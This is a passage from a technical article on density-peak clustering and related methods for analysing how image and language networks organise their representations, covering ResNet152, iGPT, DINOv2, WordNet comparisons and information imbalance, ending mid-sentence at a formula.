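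PAk often finds more peaks than a fixed k does. For the raw pixels of the 90,000 ImageNet images, Doimo found four peaks with k = 30 and 49 with PAk. PAk found more because it chose smaller neighbourhoods, which averaged between 3 and 20 images in the layers examined. A dozen nearly identical photographs can form a peak if k is 10, but if k is 30, most of each photograph's neighbours come from outside the group, which smooths the peak away. A smaller k also raises the merging threshold, to 2.19 for k = 10, but evidently not by enough to remove all the extra peaks.

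Most of the 49 peaks held only a few images, while four held more than 10,000 each. Counting peaks is therefore a poor way to compare a PAk analysis with a fixed-k one. Cluster sizes are more informative, and looking at the images in a small cluster may show whether they are near-duplicates or have nothing obvious in common.

PAk also makes the result depend on d less predictably, because d enters the volumes that determine k. A tenfold difference in density corresponds to a 12% difference in distance when d is 20, but only 2.3% when d is 100. If d is set too high, PAk stops at a smaller k, which gives rougher densities but also larger errors and a higher threshold, so adjusting Z can no longer compensate exactly.

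A useful rule for a fixed k is to choose the value at which the dimension estimates are most stable and use it for the density too, so that both refer to a similar scale. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) chose k = 16 this way in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. A newer estimator, from Carli, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) in *Density estimation via binless multidimensional integration*, first estimates the differences in log density between neighbouring points and then combines them into one density for the whole data set.

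### Comparison with k-means and hierarchical clustering

The most familiar clustering method, k-means, starts by placing k centres, where k is the chosen number of clusters. It assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its images, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Hierarchical clustering starts with each image as its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. In *single linkage*, the distance between two groups is the distance between their closest members.

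| Method | What the user must fix | Shapes it can find | Result for evenly spread images |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Number of clusters | Regions with flat boundaries | As many clusters as requested |
| Single linkage | Where to cut the tree | Any shape, but a thin chain of images can join two groups | Depends on the cut |
| Density peaks | d, Z, and k unless PAk chooses it | Any shape, if sparser regions separate the clusters | Ideally one cluster |

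On the ten points above, k-means with two centres has two stable solutions. The image at 35 belongs to the left group in one solution, giving that group a mean of 10.4, and to the right group in the other, giving that group a mean of 53.8. Which solution the program finds depends on the starting positions of the centres. Single linkage, cut into two clusters, gives the same two clusters as density peaks.

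The two spirals show the larger difference between the methods. With two centres, k-means divides the plane along a straight line, which would cut through both spirals. Density peaks can follow a curved cluster because each image only has to be near another in a denser region, even if the peak is far away. This helps with hidden layers, where the data lie on curved surfaces.

In an earlier version of density-peak clustering, a person had to pick the peaks from a plot of each image's density against its distance to the nearest denser image. The merging test replaced that judgement. d'Errico and colleagues call the new method parameter-free, but they also describe Z as a free parameter. The user no longer chooses the number of clusters, but Z still influences it, so the second description is more accurate.

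### How the method fails

**Even density.** Unlike a linear classifier, the method can't separate classes that share a cloud of even density. The typical sign is one very large cluster that splits only when Z is so low that many small, unstable clusters also appear. A small change in the layer can also change the result abruptly. In VGG19, Doimo found that a pooling step brought two large clusters closer together without mixing their images, and the merging test then joined them.

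A related check is the share of *core points*, which are images with a higher density than the lowest-density saddle point. Their cluster assignment is considered reliable. In the first half of the language model Llama 3 8B, Doimo, Serra and colleagues found a share of about 0.6 when the prompts included worked examples and about 0.2 when they didn't. DADApy's optional filter is stricter and removes an image if its density is lower than that of its cluster's highest-density saddle point.

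A group with fewer than k images can hardly form a peak, because the ball around each member has to reach outside the group. With k = 3 in the ten-point example, the density at 60 would fall from 0.100 to 0.006 and cluster C would disappear. More generally, researchers with a small sample must choose between missing real clusters and accepting false ones.

d'Errico and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits. With 60,000 images and Z = 1.6, the normalised mutual information between clusters and digits (0 for no relation, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.84. Even then, 1,065 nines ended up in clusters made up mostly of fours. With 10,000 images, they lowered Z to 1.0 to keep enough sensitivity, and the score fell to 0.76, mainly because fours and nines mixed more. When there are no labels, repeating the analysis on random halves of the data can reveal the problem, since accidental clusters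 are unlikely to reappear with similar members.

**Hubs.** The estimated density of a hub tends to be very high. An image cannot be a candidate peak if a denser hub is among its k nearest neighbours, so the largest hub at layer 34 of ResNet152 could by itself rule out most of the data set as candidate peaks. Many images may also join the hub's cluster directly, because the hub is their nearest denser neighbour. The sign of this effect is a single dominant cluster whose peak appears on very many neighbour lists. Doimo reports only one peak at layer 34, and hubs may be part of the reason. Clustering again without the hubs would show whether they hide smaller peaks.

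## What the clusters contain, layer by layer

Doimo and colleagues investigated what the density peaks contain by comparing them with ImageNet's labels at two levels, the 300 classes and the broad division into animals and artefacts. They published the ResNet152 results in 2020, and Doimo's thesis of December 2022 added other networks and the history of training. All of this work predates encoders such as DINOv2 and DINOv3.

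### The adjusted Rand index

The score they used, the *adjusted Rand index*, compares two groupings of the same images by going through every pair. The groupings agree on a pair if both put the two images together or both keep them apart. Let $a$ be the number of pairs that both put together, $b$ the number that both keep apart, and $M=N(N-1)/2$ the number of all pairs. Random groupings also agree on many pairs, so the index subtracts the number of agreements $n_c$ expected by chance:

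$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{a+b-n_c}{M-n_c},\qquad n_c=\frac{st}{M}+\frac{(M-s)(M-t)}{M}$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the numbers of pairs that the first and the second grouping put together.

Suppose a clustering of three dogs and three cars puts the dogs and one car in one cluster and the other two cars in another. Of the 15 possible pairs, the clustering joins 6 + 1 = 7 and the classes join 3 + 3 = 6. Both join the same four pairs (three of dogs and one of cars) and separate the same six, so they agree on 10. The number of agreements expected by chance is 7 × 6/15 + 8 × 9/15 = 7.6. The adjusted Rand index is therefore (10 − 7.6)/(15 − 7.6) ≈ 0.32, although only one car is in the wrong cluster.

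A single cluster containing everything always scores 0. The index also drops when one grouping is much finer than the other. If a layer had 300 perfect clusters, one for each class, its index would be 1 for the classes but only about 0.007 for animals and artefacts, because each pair of animals from different classes would count as a disagreement.

### ResNet152 from input to output

The table combines the peaks found in ResNet152 with the index at each stage.

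| Layer | Main density peaks | Index, animals and artefacts | Index, 300 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | Light images, dark images | | |
| 34 | One peak | 0 | 0 |
| 97 to 142 | Animals, artefacts | Rises to 0.22 | About 0 |
| 145 | First groups of related classes | | 0.02 |
| 148 | More groups, some single classes | | 0.12 |
| 151 | Many single classes | | 0.4 |
| 153 (output) | Mostly single classes | About 0 | 0.55 |

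The split between light and dark images has gone by layer 34, although the layer may still carry information about brightness.

At layer 142, the animal and artefact peaks together hold 97% of the images, but the index is 0.22, so the peaks are far from pure. For two equal classes and two equal clusters, the index is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the fraction of images in the correct cluster. A value of 0.22 then gives $p\approx 0.73$, so roughly a quarter of the images are in the wrong peak.

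After layer 142, the two peaks break up, and similar classes tend to end up in the same smaller peak. At layer 145, Doimo and colleagues found one peak with three fluffy dog breeds (the Samoyed, keeshond and chow) and another with the beach wagon, convertible and minivan. At layer 148, some peaks held birds, ships or buildings, while iPods, piggy banks and beer bottles already had their own peaks.

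Doimo and colleagues describe the output layer as having approximately one peak for each class, which slightly overstates the match. They count 229 peaks, and in 219 of them the most common class contributes more than 150 images. Each class has only 300 images, so these 219 peaks each hold most of the images from a different class. The other 81 of the 300 classes are split up or share a peak with a class that has more images there. In the 219 peaks, the most common class makes up 89.9% of the images on average.

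The index for animals and artefacts falls back to about 0 as the classes separate, which is the effect of fineness described above. In the output, the peaks for animals are still mostly closer to each other than to those for artefacts, so the network hasn't mixed the two groups again.

### Other classifiers

For the other networks, Doimo used the PAk density estimator and kept Z at 1.6. These are the results at the output:

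| Network | Clusters | Clusters of 200 to 400 images | Average share of the commonest class in them | Index, 300 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | | | | 0.05 |
| VGG19 | 280 | 114, with about 33,000 images | 87% | 0.33 |
| ResNet152 | 354 | | | 0.44 or 0.55 |
| Vision transformer | About 605 | 172, with about 49,000 images | 88% | About 0.55 |

ResNet152 has two index values because the set-ups differ. The index was 0.55 for the publicly available network, analysed with k = 30, and 0.44 for a copy that Doimo trained, analysed with PAk. The 354 clusters probably also came from PAk, since k = 30 gave only 229.

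The medium-sized clusters of VGG19 and the vision transformer are almost equally pure, but the two networks' indices are far apart because of the images outside those clusters. In VGG19, most of the other 57,000 images are in large peaks that contain many classes. In the transformer, more than 12,000 of the other images are in clusters of 50 to 200 images, which are still about 86% pure.

Large mixed clusters lower the index drastically because the number of pairs grows with the square of a cluster's size. If 220 classes each have a perfect cluster and the remaining 80 are grouped two to a cluster, the index is 0.88. If those 80 are all in one cluster, it is 0.08. The index can therefore be low even when most classes are cleanly separated, so it should be read together with the sizes and purity of the clusters.

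The convolutional networks develop much like ResNet152, with a single peak until the last convolutional layers. In VGG19, the clusters best match the division between animals and artefacts at layer 15, where two clusters hold 29,480 and 42,225 images. Doimo describes them as 70% animals and 57% objects. If these are shares of each cluster, only the first is clearly dominated by one category. The second would then be close to the whole data set, which is 55% artefacts.

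In the vision transformer, the clusters form earlier and are smaller. After block 7 of 24, one cluster of 7,000 images is 80% animals and another of 11,000 is 90% animals, but a mixed cluster of 40,000 remains, and the index for animals and artefacts reaches only 0.11. Between blocks 13 and 18, more than 150 clusters are over 98% animals or over 98% artefacts, and together they contain 16% of the images.

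Doimo attributes the early start partly to the many processing steps in each block and partly to the low intrinsic dimension, which lets more peaks pass the merging test. Because the dimension affects the test, the number of clusters alone is weak evidence that the transformer organises images better.

### How iGPT can have ordered neighbourhoods and an index near zero

At layer 20 of the large iGPT, about a third of an image's nearest neighbours share its class. However, the index is essentially zero in every layer, both for the classes and for animals and artefacts.

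This can happen if, for example, 90,000 images lie at equal distances along a line, sorted by class. All the images except those near a border between classes are surrounded by their own class. But the density is the same everywhere, so there is only one cluster and the index is 0. ResNet152 shows a similar gap between the two measures at layer 148, where half of an image's neighbours share its class but the index is only 0.12.

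Around layer 20 of iGPT, most clusters of 100 to 3,000 images are more than 95% animals or more than 95% artefacts. The cluster assignments are therefore not random with respect to these broad categories, although Doimo concludes that they are random with respect to the classes. The index can still be near zero if these clusters hold only a small part of the data. For example, if nine perfectly pure clusters held 1,000 images each and one mixed cluster held the other 81,000, the index for animals and artefacts would be about 0.002.

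So iGPT brought similar images together but didn't separate them into distinct groups. This is plausibly because predicting pixels, unlike classification, doesn't require the network to keep classes apart, so its representations can change gradually from one kind of image to the next.

### Before and during training

An untrained ResNet152 also has density peaks. More than 85% of the images are in clusters of over 1,000, and the number of peaks is mostly between 50 and 100. In the first two blocks, the untrained network has more peaks than the trained one, which Doimo attributes to its low intrinsic dimension. Because peaks exist without training, a claim about training has to rest on what the peaks contain, or on the many small peaks after layer 142 that the untrained network lacks.

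Doimo then followed the output layer through 90 passes over the training images. The table gives the percentage of images in clusters of each size.

| Stage | Over 10,000 images | 500 to 10,000 | 20 to 500 | Under 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67% | 21% | 4% | 8% |
| After 13 passes | 0% | 54% | 33% | 10% |
| After 55 passes | 0% | 21% | 75% | 4% |

The number of peaks rose from 57 to 137 in the first two passes and reached 394 at the end. A cluster that contains exactly one class has 300 images, so single-class clusters fall in the third column, where the counts rise mainly after pass 13.

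Label overlap grows mostly in the first 13 passes, whereas the index for the 300 classes rises steadily throughout training, to 0.45. The average difference in log density between peaks and saddle points also stops growing at pass 13. After that, more peaks separate, but they don't stand out more sharply. Training therefore seems to group similar images first and separate the classes later, the same order in which these changes appear across the layers of the finished network.

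### From saddle points to a tree of classes

The joining procedure described earlier turns the saddle points between the output layer's peaks into a tree. Suppose four peaks have these log densities at their saddle points:

| | Chow | Robin | Minivan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samoyed | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Chow | | 4 | 2 |
| Robin | | | 1 |

The densest saddle is between the two dogs, so they join first, at a height of 8. The log saddle density between the new dog branch and the robin is the average of the two dogs' values, (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5, and for the minivan it is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The robin therefore joins the dogs at 4.5, and the minivan joins last, at (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25. Labels are used only at the end, to name the leaves.

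In ResNet152's output, the tree for animals first separates mammals from other animals, then branches into dogs, reptiles, birds, insects and so on. Within the dogs, denser saddles join similar breeds. Doimo and colleagues write that the tree matches the evolutionary one "to an astonishing degree". They judged this by eye, without a score or a comparison with chance, but the match is hard to dismiss because the network wasn't given the hierarchy in training.

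One advantage of this method over studying a network's mistakes is that it would still work if the network made none.

### Kinds or visual likeness

Related animals usually look alike, so a network that grouped animals purely by appearance would produce much the same tree. Doimo and colleagues themselves explain the tree by similarities of form. The tree therefore doesn't show that the network has a concept of mammals. Only cases where related animals look different, or unrelated animals look alike, can distinguish such a concept from grouping by appearance.

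One such case is at layer 145 of ResNet152, where Doimo and colleagues list a peak of arachnids, with wolf spiders, harvestmen and ticks, and a peak of insects. But their examples of insects are the leaf beetle and two arachnids, the black and gold spider and the barn spider. Grouping by kind would have put both spiders in the arachnid peak, so appearance or background evidently counted for more at this depth. The thousand ImageNet classes would allow a more systematic test, since they include both whales and sharks. If the whales joined the sharks before they joined the land mammals, that would be evidence for grouping by appearance.

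Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) report more such cases in *Semantic Depth Matters*. They trained eight networks on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. They treated the weights connecting the last hidden layer to each class's score as the network's template for that class. They then measured the cosine similarity between every pair of templates and kept only the strongest links that joined the classes into a tree.

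Some of the links cut across kinds:

- EfficientNetV2 linked coral reefs with boletes, which are mushrooms. Both grow in clumps.
- It also linked coral reefs with the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them.
- MaxViT linked the toucan with the green mamba, a snake. Both can have green markings and appear in similar surroundings.
- MaxViT linked the robin with the concert stage, perhaps because both often have sky behind them and some instruments resemble branches.

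Filus and colleagues guessed these explanations from the most and least typical images, but a biologist would make none of these links.

To measure how specific the links are overall, they introduced *Similarity Depth*. For each linked pair, they found the most specific WordNet concept that covers both classes and counted its depth below the top of the tree, then averaged the depths. Trees built from WordNet's own similarities scored about 8.5. The eight networks scored between 7.1 and 7.6 without first dividing the classes into clusters. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, scored 7.7, and CLIP, which learned from captioned images, scored 7.8.

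Filus and colleagues take average depths of 7 to 8 as evidence of specific semantic knowledge. In their examples, though, the path to "golden retriever" reaches only "animal" at depth 7, "mammal" at 10 and "dog" at 14. An average of 7.5 could come from a mix of very specific and nearly meaningless links. DINOv2 scored high even though it was trained without category labels. However, it was trained on far more images than the eight supervised networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels.

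#### Comparison with words

Text offers a measure of meaning that doesn't depend on how things look. Dharmaretnam, Foster and Fyshe (2021), in *Words as a window*, compared convolutional networks with word embeddings, which are vectors computed from the contexts in which words occur. For a class $i$, let $I_i$ be the list of its similarities to all other classes in a hidden layer, and $D_i$ the corresponding list for the words. A pair of classes passes their test if

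$$\operatorname{corr}(I_i,D_i)+\operatorname{corr}(I_j,D_j)>\operatorname{corr}(I_i,D_j)+\operatorname{corr}(I_j,D_i)$$

that is, if each class matches its own word better than the other class's word. Chance is 50%. In ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, the pass rate rose through the layers, with dips inside the blocks.

A layer can have a high pass rate without encoding much detail. About half of all random pairs consist of an animal and an artefact. A layer that sorted images only into these two groups could pass nearly all such pairs and, by chance, half of the rest, for a total of about 75%. Pairs drawn from within one group would be a harder test.

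In a more telling control, they trained a network on CIFAR-100 images with shuffled labels until it gave 99.9% of the training images their assigned labels. The match with the word embeddings stayed low in the layers they tested. So the agreement with language appears when the labels correspond to something visible in the images, not whenever a network fits its labels.

#### Pictures of words

The clearest separation of meaning from appearance comes from a study of pictures of written words. The written words "sofa" and "couch" look no more alike than many unrelated words do. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) gave such pictures to image encoders and compared each word's ten nearest neighbours with its ten nearest in text encoders. The two largest DINOv3 models tested shared 12–14% of their neighbours with the text encoders, while vision models without detectable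 semantic structure shared at most 5%.

Some of the overlap comes from spelling, because the text encoders also place words that differ by one letter close together, even though they never process the printed words. The 5% is a rough guide to how much spelling could contribute, and the DINOv3 models are well above it. Self-supervised training on images can therefore produce some grouping by meaning where appearance gives little help, presumably because photographs often show words next to the things they name. This result is limited to printed words, so we can't infer from it whether the same models would group whales with land mammals.

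The study also shows that two models can score as similar even when one lacks semantic structure. MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images, showed none, but its largest version had a higher linear CKA with the image-and-text encoder SigLIP 2 than the largest DINOv3 did (0.54 against 0.48). The study attributes this mostly to the shapes of the words. Nobody seems to have published a density-peak analysis of ImageNet in DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, so we don't know whether their classes form separate peaks or blend into each other as in iGPT.

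### Other tests of hierarchy

Several groups have looked for a class hierarchy without estimating densities, and they find a similar division at the top.

#### Confusion patterns

If a network treats two classes as similar, it should often mistake one for the other. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* arranges the mistakes of several ImageNet classifiers in a table with one row and one column per class. With similar classes next to each other, more than 98% of the mistakes fell into two blocks, one for natural objects and one for artefacts. If mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes, only about half would fall into these blocks. Smaller blocks inside these two contained most of the mistakes.

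*What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) used ten groups, such as birds, boats and fungi, which together cover 253 classes. A ResNet-18 assigned 96.52% of images to the right group on average. This figure includes correctly classified images, so it isn't directly comparable to the 98%.

Confusions between classes are easy to collect, but they describe the network's output, not its hidden layers. An accurate network also makes few of them, so most pairs of classes have no data.

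#### Clustering class vectors

In *On the Representativeness of Convolutional Neural Networks Layers*, Garcia-Gasulla, Moreno and colleagues averaged the representations of all 50 validation images in each of the 1,000 classes. They divided the 1,000 averages from GoogLeNet into a chosen number of clusters and named each cluster after the WordNet concept that fitted it best. They measured the fit with the F1 score, which is high if the cluster contains most of the concept's classes and few others.

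| Clusters | Best-fitting concepts |
|---|---|
| 2 | Living thing, artefact |
| 3 | Living thing, artefact, conveyance |
| 4 | Mammal, living thing, artefact, conveyance |
| 8 | Bird, mammal, matter (mostly reptiles), instrumentality, wheeled vehicle, clothing, craft, structure |

With two clusters, the mean F1 score was close to 0.9, and it fell as the number of clusters rose. Even random clusters would score fairly well at first, because every class comes under "entity" and a random half of the classes would fit that concept with a score of 0.67. With eight random clusters of equal size, the score for "entity" would be only 0.22, so part of the decline would occur regardless of what the network had learned.

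The last layers gave the best clusters, but the early and middle layers also gave good ones. This seems to conflict with the result for ResNet152, where animals and artefacts separate only at layer 97. Averaging explains much of the difference. Averaging 50 images cancels most of the variation in pose and background, so two classes can have distinct averages even when their individual images overlap completely. Class averages show what a layer contains on average, and computing them requires labels from the start.

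#### Taxonomies from co-activation

Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, built a graph whose nodes are the units of a network, including the output units for the classes. They linked two units if the rank correlation of their activations over the test images was above 0.3. They then used a standard algorithm to turn each node into a vector, so that nodes well connected to each other had vectors close together. Finally, they clustered the vectors into a tree, matched its branches to WordNet concepts, and counted how many "is a kind of" relations the tree shared with WordNet.

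| Network, ImageNet | F-score, direct relations | F-score, including indirect relations |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untrained | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-152, trained with the hierarchy | 0.53 | 0.46 |

An indirect relation skips a level, such as "a German shepherd is a dog" where WordNet has "shepherd dog" in between. The untrained network scores 0.22 on direct relations, which is how much the matching step can produce on its own. It scores only 0.03 on indirect relations, so the indirect column is better evidence. All the values are somewhat optimistic because they are the best from many combinations of settings, chosen by the same comparison with WordNet.

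Even the network trained with the hierarchy scored only 0.46. This suggests that the method or the images limit how much of WordNet one can recover, and that the ordinary networks contain more of it than their scores indicate.

#### Similarity during training

*Beyond Accuracy* (Filus and Żarski, 2025), a companion study, uses the same class templates to follow six networks through training on Mini-ImageNet. After every pass, its Deep Similarity Inspector compares the similarities between templates with the similarities between the corresponding classes in WordNet.

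They describe three phases in the network's agreement with WordNet. Agreement rises steeply for about 25 passes, declines slightly while the network pushes similar classes apart, and then levels off. Accuracy improves most over the first 50 to 100 passes. Agreement peaked sooner in the convolutional networks but ended higher in the transformers.

They also ranked all classes by their similarity to the correct one in WordNet. The networks' wrong answers ended up at around 0.75, on a scale where 1 is the most similar class and random wrong answers would average about 0.5. Broad relations therefore form early in these networks too, which is consistent with the density peaks in ResNet152. The decline in the second phase is a reminder that classifiers are trained to tell similar classes apart, so closer agreement with WordNet isn't always an improvement.

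### Recovering subclasses from broad labels

These tests all look for groups broader than the training labels. One can also look for narrower groups by training a network on broad classes and checking whether the subclasses within them remain distinct. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) did this with BREEDS, a selection of ImageNet classes grouped into superclasses using a revised version of the WordNet tree. The study trained networks only on the superclass labels, then clustered the validation images within each superclass and compared the clusters with the original ImageNet classes. It varied the number of clusters from the true number of subclasses to ten times as many, in case a subclass had natural subdivisions of its own.

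The networks differed considerably in how well one could recover the subclasses. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* reports three main influences:

- **The make-up of the superclasses.** Subclasses were much easier to recover if the superclasses were arbitrary mixtures of unrelated classes than if they followed the natural hierarchy.
- **The architecture.** Vision transformers did worse than ResNets, and the type of normalisation affected which layer was best.
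- **Earlier training.** Networks pretrained on the subclass labels gave better clusters on new data than networks pretrained on superclass labels, but only if the new images were similar to the old ones.

The first result fits an explanation based on appearance. To recognise a superclass of dogs, a network can rely on features that all dogs share and ignore what distinguishes the breeds. If the superclass contains dogs, teapots and lorries, they have no shared feature, so the network has to recognise each kind on its own and they stay in separate clusters.

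The second result contrasts with the many small clusters that Doimo found in a vision transformer. That transformer had learned the narrow classes from labels, so its clusters are little evidence of what a transformer would keep without those labels.

### WordNet as a yardstick

Most of these numbers depend on WordNet. Filus and Żarski point out that it is fixed, covers many objects and requires no new human judgements for each data set. But for data sets other than ImageNet, someone has to link the labels to WordNet, and it is easy to make mistakes. When Filus and colleagues linked the CIFAR-100 labels, the default meaning of "plate" was home plate in baseball, and they had to correct it by hand.

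Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues call their own validation flawed because WordNet organises the meanings of nouns, while a network organises images. Where the two disagree, the network may lack a relation, or it may encode one that WordNet leaves out. Coral reefs and reef fish, for example, are clearly related, but neither is a kind of the other.

WordNet's branches also differ in length. On the paths that Filus and colleagues list, the golden retriever is 18 levels deep, the garbage truck 12 and the coral reef 8. The path through the nearest shared concept is 22 links long from the retriever to the truck and 20 from the retriever to the reef, but only 14 from the truck to the reef. The retriever is far from everything outside its branch mainly because zoologists have named so many levels above it. Depths and path lengths therefore mean something different for dogs than for vehicles, and an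 average over all classes depends on how many dogs the data set contains.

Shuffling the class names partly solves this problem. One can assign the names to the ends of the WordNet tree at random, recompute the score, and repeat this many times to see how often a shuffled score is as high as the real one. The tree and its branch lengths stay the same, so any score that comes from the tree's shape alone will also appear in the shuffled versions. Shuffling within the animals and within the artefacts separately is a stricter test, because it preserves the top-level division that almost every method finds. If the real score is still clearly higher, the network's groups agree with WordNet at a finer level too.

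## Finding the semantic layers from matched pairs

Comparisons with WordNet can only reveal relations that someone has put into the tree. Another way to find the layers that carry meaning is to use *matched pairs*. These are inputs that differ in form but share a meaning, such as two photographs of accordions or a photograph and its caption.

The first members of all the pairs go into one set and the second members into another, in the same order. Each set forms a cloud of points in a layer. If the layer arranges images by what they show, images that are neighbours in one cloud should have partners that are neighbours in the other. For example, if the first accordion's nearest neighbour is the first piano, the second accordion should be close to the second piano. A layer that arranges images by brightness would mostly give the two sets unrelated neighbours, because partners seldom have the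 same brightness. The method doesn't measure the distance between partners, so they can come from different models, and one of them can be text.

### Information imbalance

*Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021) introduced a score for such comparisons, called *information imbalance*. For each item $i$, find its nearest neighbour $j^*(i)$ in the first representation, $X$. Then look up the rank $r^Y$ of that neighbour in the second representation, $Y$, where the item closest to $i$ has rank 1. Acevedo and colleagues define the imbalance as the average rank, rescaled:

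$$\Delta(X\to Y)=\frac{2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^Y_{i,\,j^*(i)}$$

A low imbalance means that $X$ predicts $Y$ well. If $X$ carries no information about $Y$, every rank from 1 to N − 1 is equally likely, so the average rank is N/2 and the imbalance is about 1. If every nearest neighbour in $X$ is also the nearest in $Y$, the imbalance is 2/(N − 1), which is 0.002 for 1,000 pairs.

The two directions can differ, as they do for a parabola, $y=x^2$. Anyone who knows $x$ can calculate $y$, but $y$ leaves the sign of $x$ open. Here are six points:

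| $x$ | $y=x^2$ | Nearest in $x$ | Its rank in $y$ | Nearest in $y$ | Its rank in $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 6.25 | −2 | 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| −2 | 4 | −2.5 | 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.6 | 6.76 | 3 | 2 | −2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 1 |

The ranks in $y$ add up to 8, so $\Delta(x\to y)=\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot\tfrac{8}{6}\approx 0.53$. The ranks in $x$ add up to 13, so $\Delta(y\to x)\approx 0.87$. The two scores differ because −2.5 and 2.6 have almost equal squares but lie at opposite ends of the line. With six points the score can't fall below 0.4. As the number of points spread evenly from −1 to 1 grows, $\Delta(x\to y)$ approaches 0, while $\Delta(y\to x)$ approaches 2/3 because half of the nearest neighbours in $y$ have the opposite sign.

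Neighbourhood overlap with k = 1 is 4/6 for these points whichever variable comes first. CKA is symmetric too, so neither score can show that one representation contains more information than the other. Acevedo and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data made by multiplying a vector of ten random numbers by a matrix and adding noise. Only information imbalance showed that the original vector predicted the noisy result better than the reverse.

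Neighbourhood overlap also ignores how far a neighbour moves once it leaves the k nearest. If k is 10, a neighbour that drops from tenth to eleventh place counts the same as one that drops to last place. In another artificial test, with vectors of 100,000 numbers, CKA was already close to 1 when the second representation contained only a small fraction of the first. Information imbalance also has weaknesses. The gap between its two directions became small in that test, and the measure was less sensitive than neighbourhood overlap when the two representations shared most of their features.

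For readers who want to compute it, the DADApy package that Glielmo and colleagues describe includes information imbalance as well as neighbourhood overlap.

### Two photographs of one class

Acevedo and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, each pair showing two different examples of one class, and put one photograph from each pair in each of two sets. They fed both sets to the large versions of iGPT and DINOv2, averaged the tokens, and compared the sets at every layer. The assignment within each pair is arbitrary, so the two directions of comparison differ only by sampling error, and they report the average.

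| Model | Layer | Information imbalance | Average rank, out of 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Last | About 0.35 | About 175 |
| iGPT | 42% of the way through | About 0.65 | About 325 |
| iGPT | Last | About 0.85 | About 425 |
| No relation | | 1 | 500 |

In DINOv2 the imbalance falls through the last layer. In iGPT it reaches its minimum near the middle, at almost the same depth as the peak in label overlap, and then rises again. Acevedo and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since DINOv2's last layer, unlike iGPT's, is meant as input for other tasks.

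The average ranks are high even at the best layers, partly because the test is hard. If someone draws 1,000 pairs at random from 1,000 classes, an image has on average only about one other image of its own class in its set, so most of its nearest neighbours come from other classes. The score then depends on whether the layer relates those classes the same way for both sets. Label overlap doesn't measure this, since it only counts neighbours of the same class.

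### Photographs and captions

Captions make the test possible without class labels. Acevedo and colleagues used Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five human captions each, and joined the five into one description. They fed the descriptions to DeepSeek-V3 and kept its representations from about 60% of the way through, in the region where translations of a sentence had predicted each other best. They then compared these with every layer of the vision models. The best values were:

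| Vision model | Best layer | From captions to photographs | From photographs to captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Last | About 0.10 | About 0.30 |
| iGPT | About 40% of the way through | About 0.40 | About 0.60 |

The best layers for matching photographs with their captions are the same as in the test with pairs of photographs. This is good evidence that these layers encode meaning, because a caption has no pixels in common with its photograph. Two photographs of one class may share a typical colour or background, and a layer could match them by that instead of by meaning.

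Captions predict photographs better than photographs predict captions. When DeepSeek-V3 places two captions next to each other, their photographs are also close in DINOv2, with an average rank within the closest 5% of the set. For neighbouring photographs in DINOv2, the average rank of their captions in DeepSeek-V3 is 15%. This may be because DINOv2 also groups photographs by visual details that no caption mentions. The asymmetry describes how particular models arrange captions and photographs, so it doesn't mean that text contains more information. Model size may contribute, since DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and DINOv2 has 300 million. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because captions also predicted photographs better when Acevedo and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters.

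CLIP, which was trained on images and captions together, did worse than the two models trained separately, with a best value of about 0.25. Some of the joined descriptions were too long for CLIP's text encoder. On those short enough to fit, its value improved to 0.18, still worse than the 0.11 from DeepSeek-V3 to DINOv2.

As a control, Acevedo and colleagues shuffled one set so that each item had a random partner. The imbalance rose to about 1 at every layer. They plotted this only for translations, but state that the result was the same for photograph pairs and photograph-caption pairs. The low values therefore depend on the pairing and not merely on the shapes of the two clouds, though the control can't show whether the partners have meaning in common or something else.

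### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) makes it a central prediction that a language model and a vision model should arrange the same scenes in similar ways. The paper treats images and texts as projections of one underlying reality, which it calls Z, much as the shadows in Plato's cave are projections of real objects. It conjectures that networks with different training tasks, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of Z, and that larger models and more varied data and tasks drive the convergence.

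The main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair of a vision model and a language model, the researchers computed the neighbourhood overlap (k = 10) between the layers of one and the layers of the other, and kept the highest value. Better language models had higher overlaps with vision models.

The results from Flickr30k only partly fit the hypothesis. The imbalance from captions to DINOv2 fell from 0.15 for the small version to 0.10 for the base version, but it was no lower for the large version. iGPT, the largest vision model in the comparison, matched the captions least, so the training task matters as well as size.

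### How width and layer searches inflate scores

In 2026 several groups tested whether the evidence for convergence could be an artifact of the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways larger models score higher on these measurements even if they have nothing in common.

One is the width of the layers. Two unrelated representations have a linear CKA above zero, and the wider they are relative to the number of images, the higher it gets. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA under random pairing as

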